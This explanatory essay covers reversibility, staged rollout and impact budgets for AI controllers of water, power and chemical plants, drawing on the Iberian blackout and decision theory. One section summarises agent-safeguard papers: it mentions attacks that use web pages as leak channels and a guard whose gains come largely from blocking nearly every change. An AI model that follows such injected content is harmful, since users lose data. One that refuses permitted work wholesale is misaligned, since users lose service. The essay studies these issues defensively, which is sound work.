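# Reversibility, staged rollout and impact budgets for AI that controls large physical infrastructure

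## What AI controls in infrastructure today, and the terms needed

An AI controller is a learned program that chooses control actions, or the target values that ordinary controllers follow, for physical equipment such as a distillation column, a waterworks or a power network. Engineers call the computers, sensors and actuators that run this equipment operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing. Automated plants have run for decades on rules that engineers wrote down, but a learned program gets its rule from data or from trial and error, so nobody has written down what it will do in every condition. How much harm it can cause depends on whether people can undo its actions, how quickly they extend its authority, and how much change they allow it to make.

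### The layers of control

A waterworks that disinfects with chlorine shows how infrastructure control is usually arranged. The lowest level consists of sensors and actuators, such as an analyser that measures the chlorine remaining in the water and a pump that adds more. Above them, a feedback loop compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and adjusts the pump's speed to reduce the difference, called the error. The most common method, PID control, adds up three corrections, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. The loop typically repeats this calculation every second or faster, using a set point supplied from outside the loop.

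In the next layer, supervisory optimisation software reads flow, temperature and energy prices and sets the targets of many loops together, typically every few minutes. In refineries and chemical plants, this is often model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to plan a series of adjustments, makes the first one, then plans again from new measurements. Human operators watch all of this from a control room, usually through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. They can change a target, switch a loop to manual or stop a pump.

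A safety system is independent of these layers, ideally with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. It uses interlocks, which are fixed rules that block an action or force a shutdown under set conditions. If a detector picks up chlorine gas in the storage room, the supply valve closes, whatever target the optimiser or the operator has set. Power networks have the same layers under other names. Governors on generators correct the frequency within seconds, dispatch software recalculates output every few minutes, and protective relays open a breaker in a fraction of a second when a line faults.

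An AI controller can go into most of these places, and its authority differs greatly from one to the next.

| Layer | What AI can do there | Authority this gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Estimate a missing reading, flag a faulty instrument | None directly, though a wrong estimate misleads every layer above |
| Feedback loops | Replace the loop and drive the valve or pump itself | The most immediate: no conventional controller stands between it and the equipment |
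| Supervisory optimisation | Choose the targets that ordinary loops follow | Broad but slower; engineers can put limits on the targets |
| Human operators | Recommend an action | None on paper; in practice, as much as operators give it by accepting its advice |
| Independent safety system | Nothing, in a cautious design | None: the AI should have no means of changing an interlock |

Of the positions that give AI real power, the supervisory one looks the safest, because the old control loops and interlocks stay in place underneath. But an interlock trips only on conditions its designers foresaw, mostly fast and measurable ones such as abnormal pressure or a gas leak. A controller that slowly draws down a reservoir, or keeps disinfection slightly too low for a week, may never trip one.

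Government guidance so far assumes modest uses of AI. Nine agencies in seven countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sorts its examples by the Purdue model, a standard way to divide industrial systems into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. At level 1, some local controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state. At levels 2 and 3, AI gives early warnings of equipment trouble, forecasts maintenance and makes recommendations to operators. None of the examples has AI setting targets for a whole plant. The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that large language models almost certainly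 should not make safety decisions.

### Advisory mode and closed loop

In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop mode, the AI's output goes straight to the equipment without a person approving each action. The same model can run in either mode on the same screen, and switching may take one software setting. That setting matters more for safety than most features of the model, because in advisory mode a bad output does no harm until someone acts on it.

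Advisory mode has two limits. First, operators come to rely on the advice, and CISA and its partners warn that these operators can then miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it. Second, a person can carefully judge a new chemical dose every half hour, but not several hundred recommendations an hour, so a controller that works that fast has to run in closed loop or lose most of its advantage.

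Engineers can limit an AI that controls a plant in closed loop. They can confine it to a range of permitted targets, cap how far it moves a target in one step, and give operators a switch that hands the plant to a fallback controller, meaning the conventional controller or manual procedure used when the AI is off. CISA and its partners ask for such a fallback in any process that AI runs.

### Reinforcement learning

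Much of the research on safe AI control assumes reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step the agent observes a state *s* (the readings of the plant), takes an action *a* (such as setting a new pump speed) and receives a reward *r*, a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on; an agent with a good estimate of Q takes the action with the highest Q. Discounting matters in slow systems because it reduces the weight of delayed harms. With one step a minute and γ = 0.99, a harm one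 hour away counts at about 55% of its size, and a harm one day away at less than a millionth.

Learning by trial and error on a live plant is expensive and can be dangerous, so researchers approach it indirectly. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more than two years of logs from 480 sensor channels at a pilot filtration plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. No simulator of the plant exists and safety concerns limit direct experiments, so their agent makes predictions but controls nothing. It learns to predict the discounted sum of future readings, such as membrane pressure, which is a value function with a sensor reading in place of the reward. Coblin and colleagues call this a step toward closed-loop control. Their narrower aim was to find out whether a model built from old logs can pick good settings for a learning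 program before that program goes live. The simplest models, which look up similar moments in the logs, mostly could. For most sensors, the neural networks' simulated readings collapsed after 50 to 100 steps, or less than two minutes at one reading a second.

### Where AI is in control in late 2026

Chemical and gas processing has gone furthest in using learned controllers in the strict sense. AI runs some units in closed loop, including a distillation unit at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials and gas treatment at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili plant.

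Power grid operators are far more cautious. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that AI tools for electricity "remain at the pilot stage". It cited an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning but only 23% used it in daily operations, for tasks such as forecasting demand. Operators wanted software to advise them on critical decisions but wanted to make those decisions themselves.

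In March, the Electric Power Research Institute demonstrated a control-room tool that answers plain-language questions about alarms, and its newest feature was "basic suggested actions" (EPRI, 2026). In July, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) described US Department of Energy funding for tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time. By October, utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. That is a serious obstacle to closed-loop control, because operators cannot learn from a bad decision they cannot reconstruct.

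How much to automate also depends on the consequences of failure. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study, would allow more automation in customer energy reports than in protection, the function that disconnects faulty equipment. For protection, it suggests hybrid designs with fallback and manual modes.

AI's role has changed most in the water sector. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of large US utilities from before the release of ChatGPT, found that 12 of 49 had used AI in some form and none had a fully integrated application. Only 13% of the utilities contacted replied, so the share is rough, but the comments were clearly wary of full automation. One respondent wrote that "a water system should never be 'set on automatic'".

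South Korea's state water company, K-water, has since done something close to that. It completed a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022 and planned to equip 43 plants by the end of 2024, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. In October 2025, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) presented all 43 as established. The system covers eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone. Every one to five minutes, its models use live readings to calculate valve openings, mixer speeds, and doses of chlorine, ozone and coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle. For coagulant, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, then applies a model for conditions such as heavy rain or algae. An operator working from laboratory tests needed over 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change.

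At that pace, the eight processes together produce roughly 100 to 500 recalculations an hour. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, Hwaseong has 25 employees who work in teams of four, and human involvement in the dosing rates is minimal. Chemical dosing there is in effect closed loop. It is less certain how far this holds at the other 42 plants, because Shin does not say which processes run without approval. The evidence also comes from the operator and concerns money. Shin reports savings of about $6.8 million a year and promises "zero human error", but gives no count of operator overrides or of the AI's own mistakes. An early project at Hwaseong cut chemical use by 4%, which is a modest gain compared with the risk of dosing a city's water incorrectly.

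Most of K-water's models also do not use reinforcement learning. Shin lists random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and similar techniques, which learn from one to three years of operating records to predict a suitable setting. An impact penalty is a term subtracted from an AI's reward in proportion to how much the AI changes the world beyond its task. These models have no reward, so such a penalty has no obvious place in them, and any limit has to be applied outside the model. The US survey, citing the water engineer Walski, describes a weakness they share: a model trained on past records will sooner or later meet conditions that those records do not contain.

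The use of AI in water treatment is spreading. K-water sold its technology to Hanoi in October 2026, six months after its first export, to Ho Chi Minh City (김, 2026, *수자원공사, 베트남에 2호 AI 정수장 기술수출...하루 30만톤 수돗물 생산*). In November, the telecoms company KT and K-water announced plans to bring AI to dams as well as treatment plants (조, 2026, *KT·수자원공사, 댐·정수장에 피지컬 AI 도입 추진*). Mistakes at a dam are more serious because operators cannot recover water once it has gone through the gates. Busan Metropolitan City plans to complete an autonomous treatment project in 2029. In the United States, the work is still at the trial stage. A Water Research Foundation project will test machine-learning control of wastewater disinfection at full scale, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection*.

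AI does not currently control any climate intervention. Researchers have proposed controllers that would adjust each year the amount of reflective aerosol that aircraft release into the stratosphere, but these controllers exist only in climate models.

### Reversibility, staged rollout and impact budgets

Reversibility is how fully people can return a system to its earlier condition after an action, taking into account the time and cost of doing so. Staged rollout means giving a controller more authority, area or time in steps, with each step depending on evidence from the last. An impact budget is a fixed limit on how much change a controller may cause in a given time or in total.

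Reversibility, staged rollout and impact budgets belong together because each addresses a risk the others leave open. Suppose an AI controller adds too little chlorine to drinking water. While the water is still in the treatment works, operators can add more chlorine or divert the water. Once it reaches homes, they can warn people but can't undo the exposure of those who have already drunk it. The recovery window is the time between an action and the point at which people can no longer prevent its harm, and here it is a matter of hours. Knowing the window helps a designer see which errors are dangerous, but it doesn't prevent them. Staged rollout limits how much of the system depends on the AI before there is evidence of how well it works. If the AI runs one treatment line out of ten, a fault that nobody foresaw reaches a tenth of the water. But the AI can perform well for months at one stage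 and then make a serious error within an hour. An impact budget limits such an error, for instance by capping how far the AI may change the dose before a person has to check it. The designer needs to know the recovery window to set that cap, since a change that is harmless for ten minutes may be impossible to repair by the evening.

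## How to sort control actions by whether they can be undone

An operator who opens a circuit breaker by mistake can close it again in seconds. But if opening it helped start a blackout, engineers may need most of a day to restore power, and they cannot undo any deaths it caused. "Reversible" can therefore mean three different things: that the actuator can move back, that the physical state can return to what it was, or that people can repair the consequences.

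Actuators can nearly always return to their earlier positions, so almost every action in a controller's log has an obvious opposite. This makes the log a poor guide to risk. The physical state recovers more slowly, if at all. A steam valve closes in a moment, but the liquid it heated may take hours to cool. Consequences are slower still to recover from, because many of them occur outside the plant, such as flooded houses or illness.

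### A test based on time

An action is reversible in practice only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_undo < W

Here t_detect is the time from the action until a sensor or a person detects a problem, and t_decide is the time then needed to choose a response. The undo time, t_undo, is the time from that choice until the physical state is back in a safe range, usually long after the actuator has moved. W is the recovery window.

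Whether a control action can be undone depends on the sensors and staff as well as the equipment. Suppose a waterworks doses too little chlorine, and the water takes four hours to reach the first homes. An online analyser detects the error after 10 minutes, the operator decides what to do after another 20, and the extra chlorine takes an hour to mix through the tank. The correction takes 90 minutes in total, so the action counts as reversible. Without the analyser, if the waterworks relied on a laboratory sample every twelve hours, the same error could go unnoticed until long after people had drunk the water.

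The designer should enter the slowest plausible times, because an action that passes the test on an average day may fail it at night with one operator on shift. The test covers only timing, so the designer also needs a separate estimate of how bad the harm would be.

The table below applies the test to eight actions. The times are approximate, and an engineer would replace them with figures for a particular site.

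| Action | Moving the actuator back | Restoring the physical state | Consequences to repair | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a power line in or out | Seconds | Flows return at once; voltages elsewhere may not | None, unless other equipment disconnects first | Passes with a wide voltage margin, fails with a narrow one |
| Disconnect a generator | Seconds | Minutes to many hours to restart it | None if reserves cover the loss; otherwise a spreading outage | Passes while reserves last |
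| Raise a chemical reactor's temperature | Seconds | Minutes to hours of cooling | Spoiled product, or an explosion | Passes only while cooling can outpace the reaction |
| Let sulphur in the feed reach a catalyst it poisons | Seconds | Days to regenerate the catalyst, or never | Lost production, a new catalyst | Fails unless a sensor upstream catches the sulphur |
| Open a dam's gates | Minutes | Weeks or seasons to refill the reservoir | Flood damage, possibly deaths | Fails for the water; warnings can still save people until the flood arrives |
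| Add too little chlorine to drinking water | Seconds | An hour or so, inside the works | Illness | Passes until the water leaves the works |
| Release a little reflective aerosol in the stratosphere | Immediate | A year or two for the particles to fall out | Too small to measure | Fails, but the harm is slight |
| Cool the climate with aerosol for many years | Days to stop the flights | The hidden warming returns within years | Abrupt warming for farms and ecosystems | Fails, because stopping does harm of its own |

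Moving the actuator takes about as long for a chlorine pump as for a dam gate, but the results differ. The aerosol rows also show why severity needs its own estimate. Nobody can collect the particles from a small release, yet the release is far less dangerous than many actions that count as reversible.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. AI did not cause it, but the blackout shows why reversibility has to be judged for a sequence of actions as well as for each one. Operators took a series of steps that they could have reversed individually, yet the grid reached a state from which they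 could not bring it back.

The steps did harm through their effect on voltage, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains for non-specialists. On an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work, which engineers call reactive power. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. A power line produces a nearly constant amount, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts absorption to a quarter. A lightly loaded line therefore tends to raise the voltage.

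Half an hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth between parts of the grid, first from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators responded with measures from a protocol shared by the Spanish and French grid companies, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). They cut exports to France and reconnected ten lines to strengthen the network. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. The swings died down, but with more lines carrying less power in total, each line was more lightly loaded, and fewer reactors were left to hold the voltage down.

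By 12:32 the voltage on the main network had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV), well under the Spanish limit of 435 kV. Then large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less, and the voltage climbed. Generators disconnect themselves, or "trip", when the voltage gets too high for their equipment. Each trip further reduced both the absorption of reactive power and the load on the lines, which raised the voltage for the remaining generators.

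Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the expert panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026). The time operators had left at any earlier moment is the time from that moment to 12:33:18.

| Time | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 12:22 | Second episode of swings ends | About 11 minutes |
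| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise quickly | 78 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW | 21 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW | 2 seconds |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW | 1 second |

The automatic defences then worked as designed but did not prevent the blackout. They disconnect customers when generation runs short, and their designers had mainly expected low frequency. Bialek (2026) points out in the slides *Iberian blackout* that disconnecting customers also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which raised the voltage further. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24. Spain and Portugal lost all their load, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

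Restoring supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the last reconnections at around 17 hours. Engineers tried and failed to restart several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, from their own power stations, so they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Closing breakers was a small part of the job, because crews also had to start generators, match supply to demand in small islands of the grid, and join the islands without causing another collapse.

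The obvious way to undo the voltage rise was to reconnect the shunt reactors. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in service. Operators had reconnected some of them after the swings, and ENTSO-E credits this with steadying the voltage until then. But operators had to switch the reactors manually, and they could not have decided to reconnect the rest and done so in 78 seconds. Counting from 12:22, they had eleven minutes, which might have been enough. For almost all of that time, though, the voltage was within limits and they had no clear reason to hurry.

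Several of the panel's recommendations would shorten or lengthen terms of the test. Better monitoring of oscillations and of spare reactive power would shorten t_detect. Automatic switching of shunt reactors would remove most of t_decide and t_undo. Holding Spain to the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe would lengthen W, because voltage would have to rise further before generators started to trip. The same recommendations suit an AI controller, but a model trained to imitate past operators would probably have made the same moves as the Spanish operators, because they were following an established protocol.

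### Why a fixed list of safe actions fails

Whether reconnecting a line is safe depends on the state of the grid, though most lists of safe grid actions would include it. Suppose reconnecting a line raises the voltage nearby by 10 kV. If the voltage starts at 405 kV, it ends up 20 kV below Spain's limit. If it starts at 428 kV, it rises to 438 kV, where some generators may disconnect, since Spanish rules required them to stay on only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some relays were set even lower than the rules allowed. The operator can reverse the action equally fast in both cases, but may have hours to do so in the first and only a few seconds in the second.

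Chemical reactors have the same property. If a reactor's cooling system can remove 5 MW of heat and a controller closes the coolant valve by a fifth to save energy, the system can then remove only 4 MW. At half load the reaction gives off 2 MW, so the reactor doesn't overheat. At full load it gives off 4.5 MW, and the reactor warms up. Warmer reactants react faster and give off more heat, which widens the gap between the heat produced and the heat removed. The controller can bring the temperature back down by reopening the valve, but only if it does so before the reaction gives off more than the 5 MW that the cooling system can remove with the valve fully open.

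Control actions that are easy to undo individually can be hard to undo as a series. Imagine a grid at 420 kV with 15 kV to spare, and a switching step that adds 4 kV and takes three minutes to reverse. One such step is harmless, but four add 16 kV, which exceeds the margin, and take twelve minutes to undo one at a time. Each step increases the total undo time and reduces the remaining margin. A controller that checks each step separately, using only the current voltage to reflect earlier ones, can approve three steps without accounting for the combination of a 3 kV margin and a nine-minute undo time.

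Control engineers think in terms of a recoverable region, the set of states from which the available controls can still bring the system back before harm occurs. Before any action, it is useful to check that the system will still be inside that region afterwards, with some margin for a surprise such as the loss of a large plant. The check has to account for earlier actions whose effects have not fully arrived. It also has to cover doing nothing, since the system can leave the region if the controller holds its valves still while demand rises.

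Such a check takes time, and operators can switch equipment faster than the check can run. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. In one ten-minute stretch, operators took 17 reactors out of service, put 5 lines into service and changed 2 voltage targets on the direct-current links. Software that looks for dangerous combinations typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so all 24 changes could fall between one run and the next. The utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the review and have an interest in where the blame falls, but the list of switching actions comes from ENTSO-E's factual report.

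EPRI notes that operators normally pause between switching actions to see what each one did. An AI controller could make those 24 changes in a few seconds, so it needs a built-in pause too, probably a longer one relative to its speed. A sensible minimum pause is the time the system takes to settle plus the time the analysis takes to run.

### Reversibility classes for AI agents

Developers of AI agents that operate software face a related problem, since an agent can delete a database about as easily as it can read one. Three papers from 2026 propose ways to label an agent's actions by how far someone can undo them: *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi), *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues) and *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang). Their categories overlap a good deal.

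| What undoing takes | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the action changes nothing | R0, no effect | No tier | Idempotent |
| An exact return to the earlier state | R1, restorable | T1; T2 if a stated condition holds | Reversible |
| A repair that leaves some cost or trace | R2, compensable | T3 | Compensable |
| A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | R3, hard to recover | No tier | No class |
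| Nothing works | R4, irreversible | T4 and T5 | Irreversible |

Waghmare and Sufi assign each action a class using a registry that lists each tool with rules about its arguments. An action's worst effect determines its class, and any action the registry doesn't cover gets R4. An action qualifies for R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outside party has seen the changed state or acted on it. Under their suggested policy, the agent acts freely at R0, acts and then notifies at R1, asks first at R2 unless it has a pre-approved budget, asks every time at R3, and never takes an R4 action on its own.

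Their registry lists 536 tools. They ran 738 checks of its rules, covering 40 tools, and every check gave the expected class. But the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them. In a separate review, one of the two authors approved ratings, mostly proposed by an AI, for 148 tools. Only 75 ratings matched the registry and 67 were stricter, so even the two people who wrote the scheme may disagree about what counts as reversible.

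The scheme did better on recordings of agents under attack. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and their program would have stopped the agent for approval at all 29. A simpler rule that stops the agent before every write caught 18. The program made 9 more approval requests than the simpler rule across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 attacks that only the program caught depend on treating web pages as a possible channel for leaks when the agent reads them, so the five classes themselves contributed little to the improvement.

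Their most useful finding for infrastructure is about undo operations that failed. After an agent edited a file and a colleague edited another paragraph of it, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. A standard undo for Git, the version-control program, restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. Similarly, in physical infrastructure, other controllers, protective relays and customers respond to a change within seconds, and restoring the old setting does not reverse their responses. In Spain, lowering the voltage again would not have reconnected the plants that had already tripped.

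The three conditions for R1 fit plants badly. A controller can record that a reactor was at 80 °C, but it can't restore that temperature directly. It can only change the cooling and wait. Waghmare and Sufi put physical changes under R3, where the agent has to ask every time. At the pace of K-water's Hwaseong plant, that would mean a request every 7 to 36 seconds, and the operators would soon approve requests without reading them. The scheme also makes the time available for undoing an optional note, although in a plant that time often determines whether an action can be undone. It also assumes that tools work as intended, but valves in a plant sometimes stick.

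Kang and colleagues give each action a score between 0 and 1. Before an agent acts, their program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, scores each step, and takes the lowest:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the undo sequence π

An action that can be exactly reversed scores close to 1, one that can be repaired with some loss scores lower, and an irreversible one scores 0. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.80. Tier T2 suits physical systems better than a fixed label because its score applies only while a stated condition holds. For example, a plant engineer could write that closing a coolant valve is reversible while the reactor gives off less than 3 MW.

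Taking the minimum finds the least reversible step but misses damage that accumulates across steps, as the Iberian case shows. If every line and reactor switch has an exact inverse, each scores near 1, and so does a series of twenty. The formula also leaves out time, so an undo sequence that takes an hour scores as well as one that takes a second.

The test results are mixed too. Kang and colleagues tried the program with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, most clearly for weaker models on airline tasks. On retail tasks, scores fell for five of the six models, and the program most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can have good reason to request. In one comparison, a version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087 over no protection,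 and the full version gained 0.080. Much of the benefit may therefore come from refusing to act. Refusing is a workable fallback for airline bookings, but a plant has to keep running even when its controller declines to adjust it.

Zhai and colleagues studied what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. They showed that an agent's freedom to adapt depends on what it has already done, because no planning can remove the burden of offsetting a compensable action or the effect of an irreversible one. Their algorithm finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, rolls back to just before it, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again.

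Zhai and colleagues' argument supports putting irreversible steps as late as possible in a plan for controlling infrastructure. Their rollback method transfers less well, because it assumes that nothing else changes while the agent undoes its steps. They also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of available tools that either have no effects or have effects that can be exactly undone. This number could mislead for a plant, because a controller with 99 harmless pumps and one dam gate whose releases can't be undone would score 0.99.

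### Learning reversibility from records

All three schemes need someone to write down in advance what can be undone. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues published a method in 2021 that avoids this, and Kang and colleagues count it among their forerunners. It trains a neural network to guess which of two observations from a recording came first. Intact vases nearly always come before broken ones, so the network guesses their order with high confidence, which signals a one-way change. If a door is sometimes open before it is closed and sometimes the reverse, the network can do no better than 50%, and the change is probably reversible. Designers can then penalize the agent for one-way changes while it learns, or use a filter to block them.

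The method worked on the small simulated tasks of its time, including balancing a pole and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out. Relative reachability addresses the same concern with an impact penalty for states the agent can no longer reach.

Plant records are harder to learn from than games, because the order of events reflects what operators did as well as what physics allows. A reservoir that falls every day and refills every night looks reversible until a dry summer, when it stops refilling. A filter that clogs slowly over a year makes every action taken during that year look irreversible. Rare disasters cause the most serious difficulty. Before April 2025, Europe had never had a blackout caused by high voltage, and its grid records contained many lines switched out and back in, so a neural network trained on those records would have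 rated line switching as reversible.

Records can still supply part of the time-based test. Engineers can measure how long the plant took to return to its earlier range after each past adjustment, separately for high and low load, and use the slowest cases as t_undo. The recovery window is harder to measure because a well-run plant almost never reaches the end of it. Engineers have to estimate it from a physical model of the plant or from accidents at other plants.

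## When to wait for evidence and when to commit

If operators can't undo a change, their main protection is to learn more before making it. But collecting evidence takes time and money, and equipment keeps ageing in the meantime. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, first for land and forests and later for factories and climate policy. Their method also suits decisions about AI controllers.

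### A worked example

Suppose a water utility is considering handing its treatment works to an AI controller and scrapping the old control system, which would make the change permanent. The utility gains 100 units of value if the controller suits the works and loses 150 if it doesn't. Its engineers estimate a 70% chance that the controller will suit the works. The utility can commit now or first pilot the controller on one treatment line, which would reduce its payoff by 10 units.

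| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Run a pilot that always reveals the truth | 0.7 × 100 − 10 | 60 |
| Run a pilot that catches 60% of bad cases | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 150 − 10 | 42 |

The pilot helps because the utility can drop the controller after a bad result and avoid the loss of 150. The imperfect pilot misses 40% of the bad cases, which leaves a 12% chance that the utility commits to a bad controller after a reassuring trial.

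A pilot's value, before subtracting its cost, is the probability that its result changes the decision multiplied by the average saving when it does. This is 45 for the perfect pilot (30% of 150) and 27 for the imperfect one (18% of 150). If a pilot costs more than its value, the utility does better to commit immediately.

### Option value

Option value is the extra expected value of being able to decide later, with better information, instead of now. The idea comes from two papers on the loss of natural land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even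 if they are not risk-averse. The utility would make this mistake if it went ahead because 25 is more than zero.

In symbols, with C as the benefit of committing, K as the benefit of keeping the old system, and E as the probability-weighted average:

option value = E[max(C, K)] − max(E[C], E[K])

In the first term, the utility learns the truth before choosing the better course, while in the second it has to choose using averages alone. In the example the terms are 70 and 25, so the option value is 45, which is also the most the utility should pay for a perfect pilot. Option value is never negative, because someone who learns the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it.

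Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm that invests irreversibly uses up its option, so it should count the option's value as part of the investment's cost. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this theory and the environmental one are mathematically equivalent in a simple two-period setting. The ability to postpone and the information an investor expects to gain have value only in combination.

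*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. That figure doesn't carry over directly to an AI controller, because the paper assumes that benefits and costs drift over time, so an investor learns about them just by watching. A utility learns little by waiting about whether a controller suits its own infrastructure, because someone has to test it there.

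### When information is worth nothing

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay has no option value if it can't resolve the uncertainty. If the utility postpones for a year without running any test, it faces the same odds as before and has lost a year of benefits.

A pilot can also produce a lot of data without affecting the decision. Suppose the imperfect pilot raises a false alarm for 40% of good controllers. An alarm is then more likely to come from a good controller than a bad one, and a utility that went ahead despite it would still gain about 2 on average. The pilot is therefore worth nothing, because the utility should go ahead whatever the result.

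The value of a pilot also depends on how confident people already are. If a perfect pilot costs 10, it is worth running when the chance of a good outcome is between 10% and about 93%. The utility should drop the idea if the chance is below that range and commit without a pilot if it is above.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) models waiting and piloting as separate choices for a business considering AI. In this model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Rapid AI progress can favour delay, because a system installed today may capture only part of later improvements. A firm that expects much better AI next year therefore has more reason to wait, though less so if engineers can replace the AI model without rebuilding everything around it. The analysis covers only business returns, so a utility would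 also have to account for harm to the public.

### When cheap reversal can replace waiting

Now suppose the utility keeps the old control system as a fallback and can return to it at a cost of 30 before any harm occurs. Committing immediately is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30 = 61, slightly more than running the perfect pilot first. The imperfect pilot isn't worth running, because it costs 10 and would save only 5.4 on average, by avoiding the reversal cost of 30 in 18% of cases.

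*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows that in the limiting case of a fully reversible investment, uncertainty has no effect on timing. The result depends on noticing the problem in time, which is the test t_detect + t_decide + t_undo < W from the previous section. If the utility notices only 60% of bad cases before the recovery window closes, the value of committing falls from 61 to about 47, so better sensors can be worth more than a longer trial.

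Reversibility matters even more when people can learn only by using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this as learning by doing, in which wider use makes hidden harm more likely to show. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 a year but has a 60% chance of also doing harm of 2 a year. Using it for one year loses 0.2 on average. But in Gans's model, a year of full use reveals whether the harm is real, and people can stop if it is. There is a 40% chance that it isn't, in which case they can gain another 1 in the second year. Counting next year's gains at 90%, this adds 0.36 on average, so trying the technology is worthwhile. If people can't reverse adoption, it is best in the model to start with partial adoption when the believed chance of harm is in a middle range, because wider use reveals more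 but also locks in more harm.

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning of that kind and find that adoption should be gradual, starting slowly and then speeding up. AI controllers involve both kinds of learning, because engineers can find some faults with simulators and old plant records, while others appear only on live equipment. It makes sense to do the laboratory work first, then go live on a scale small enough for operators to reverse the deployment.

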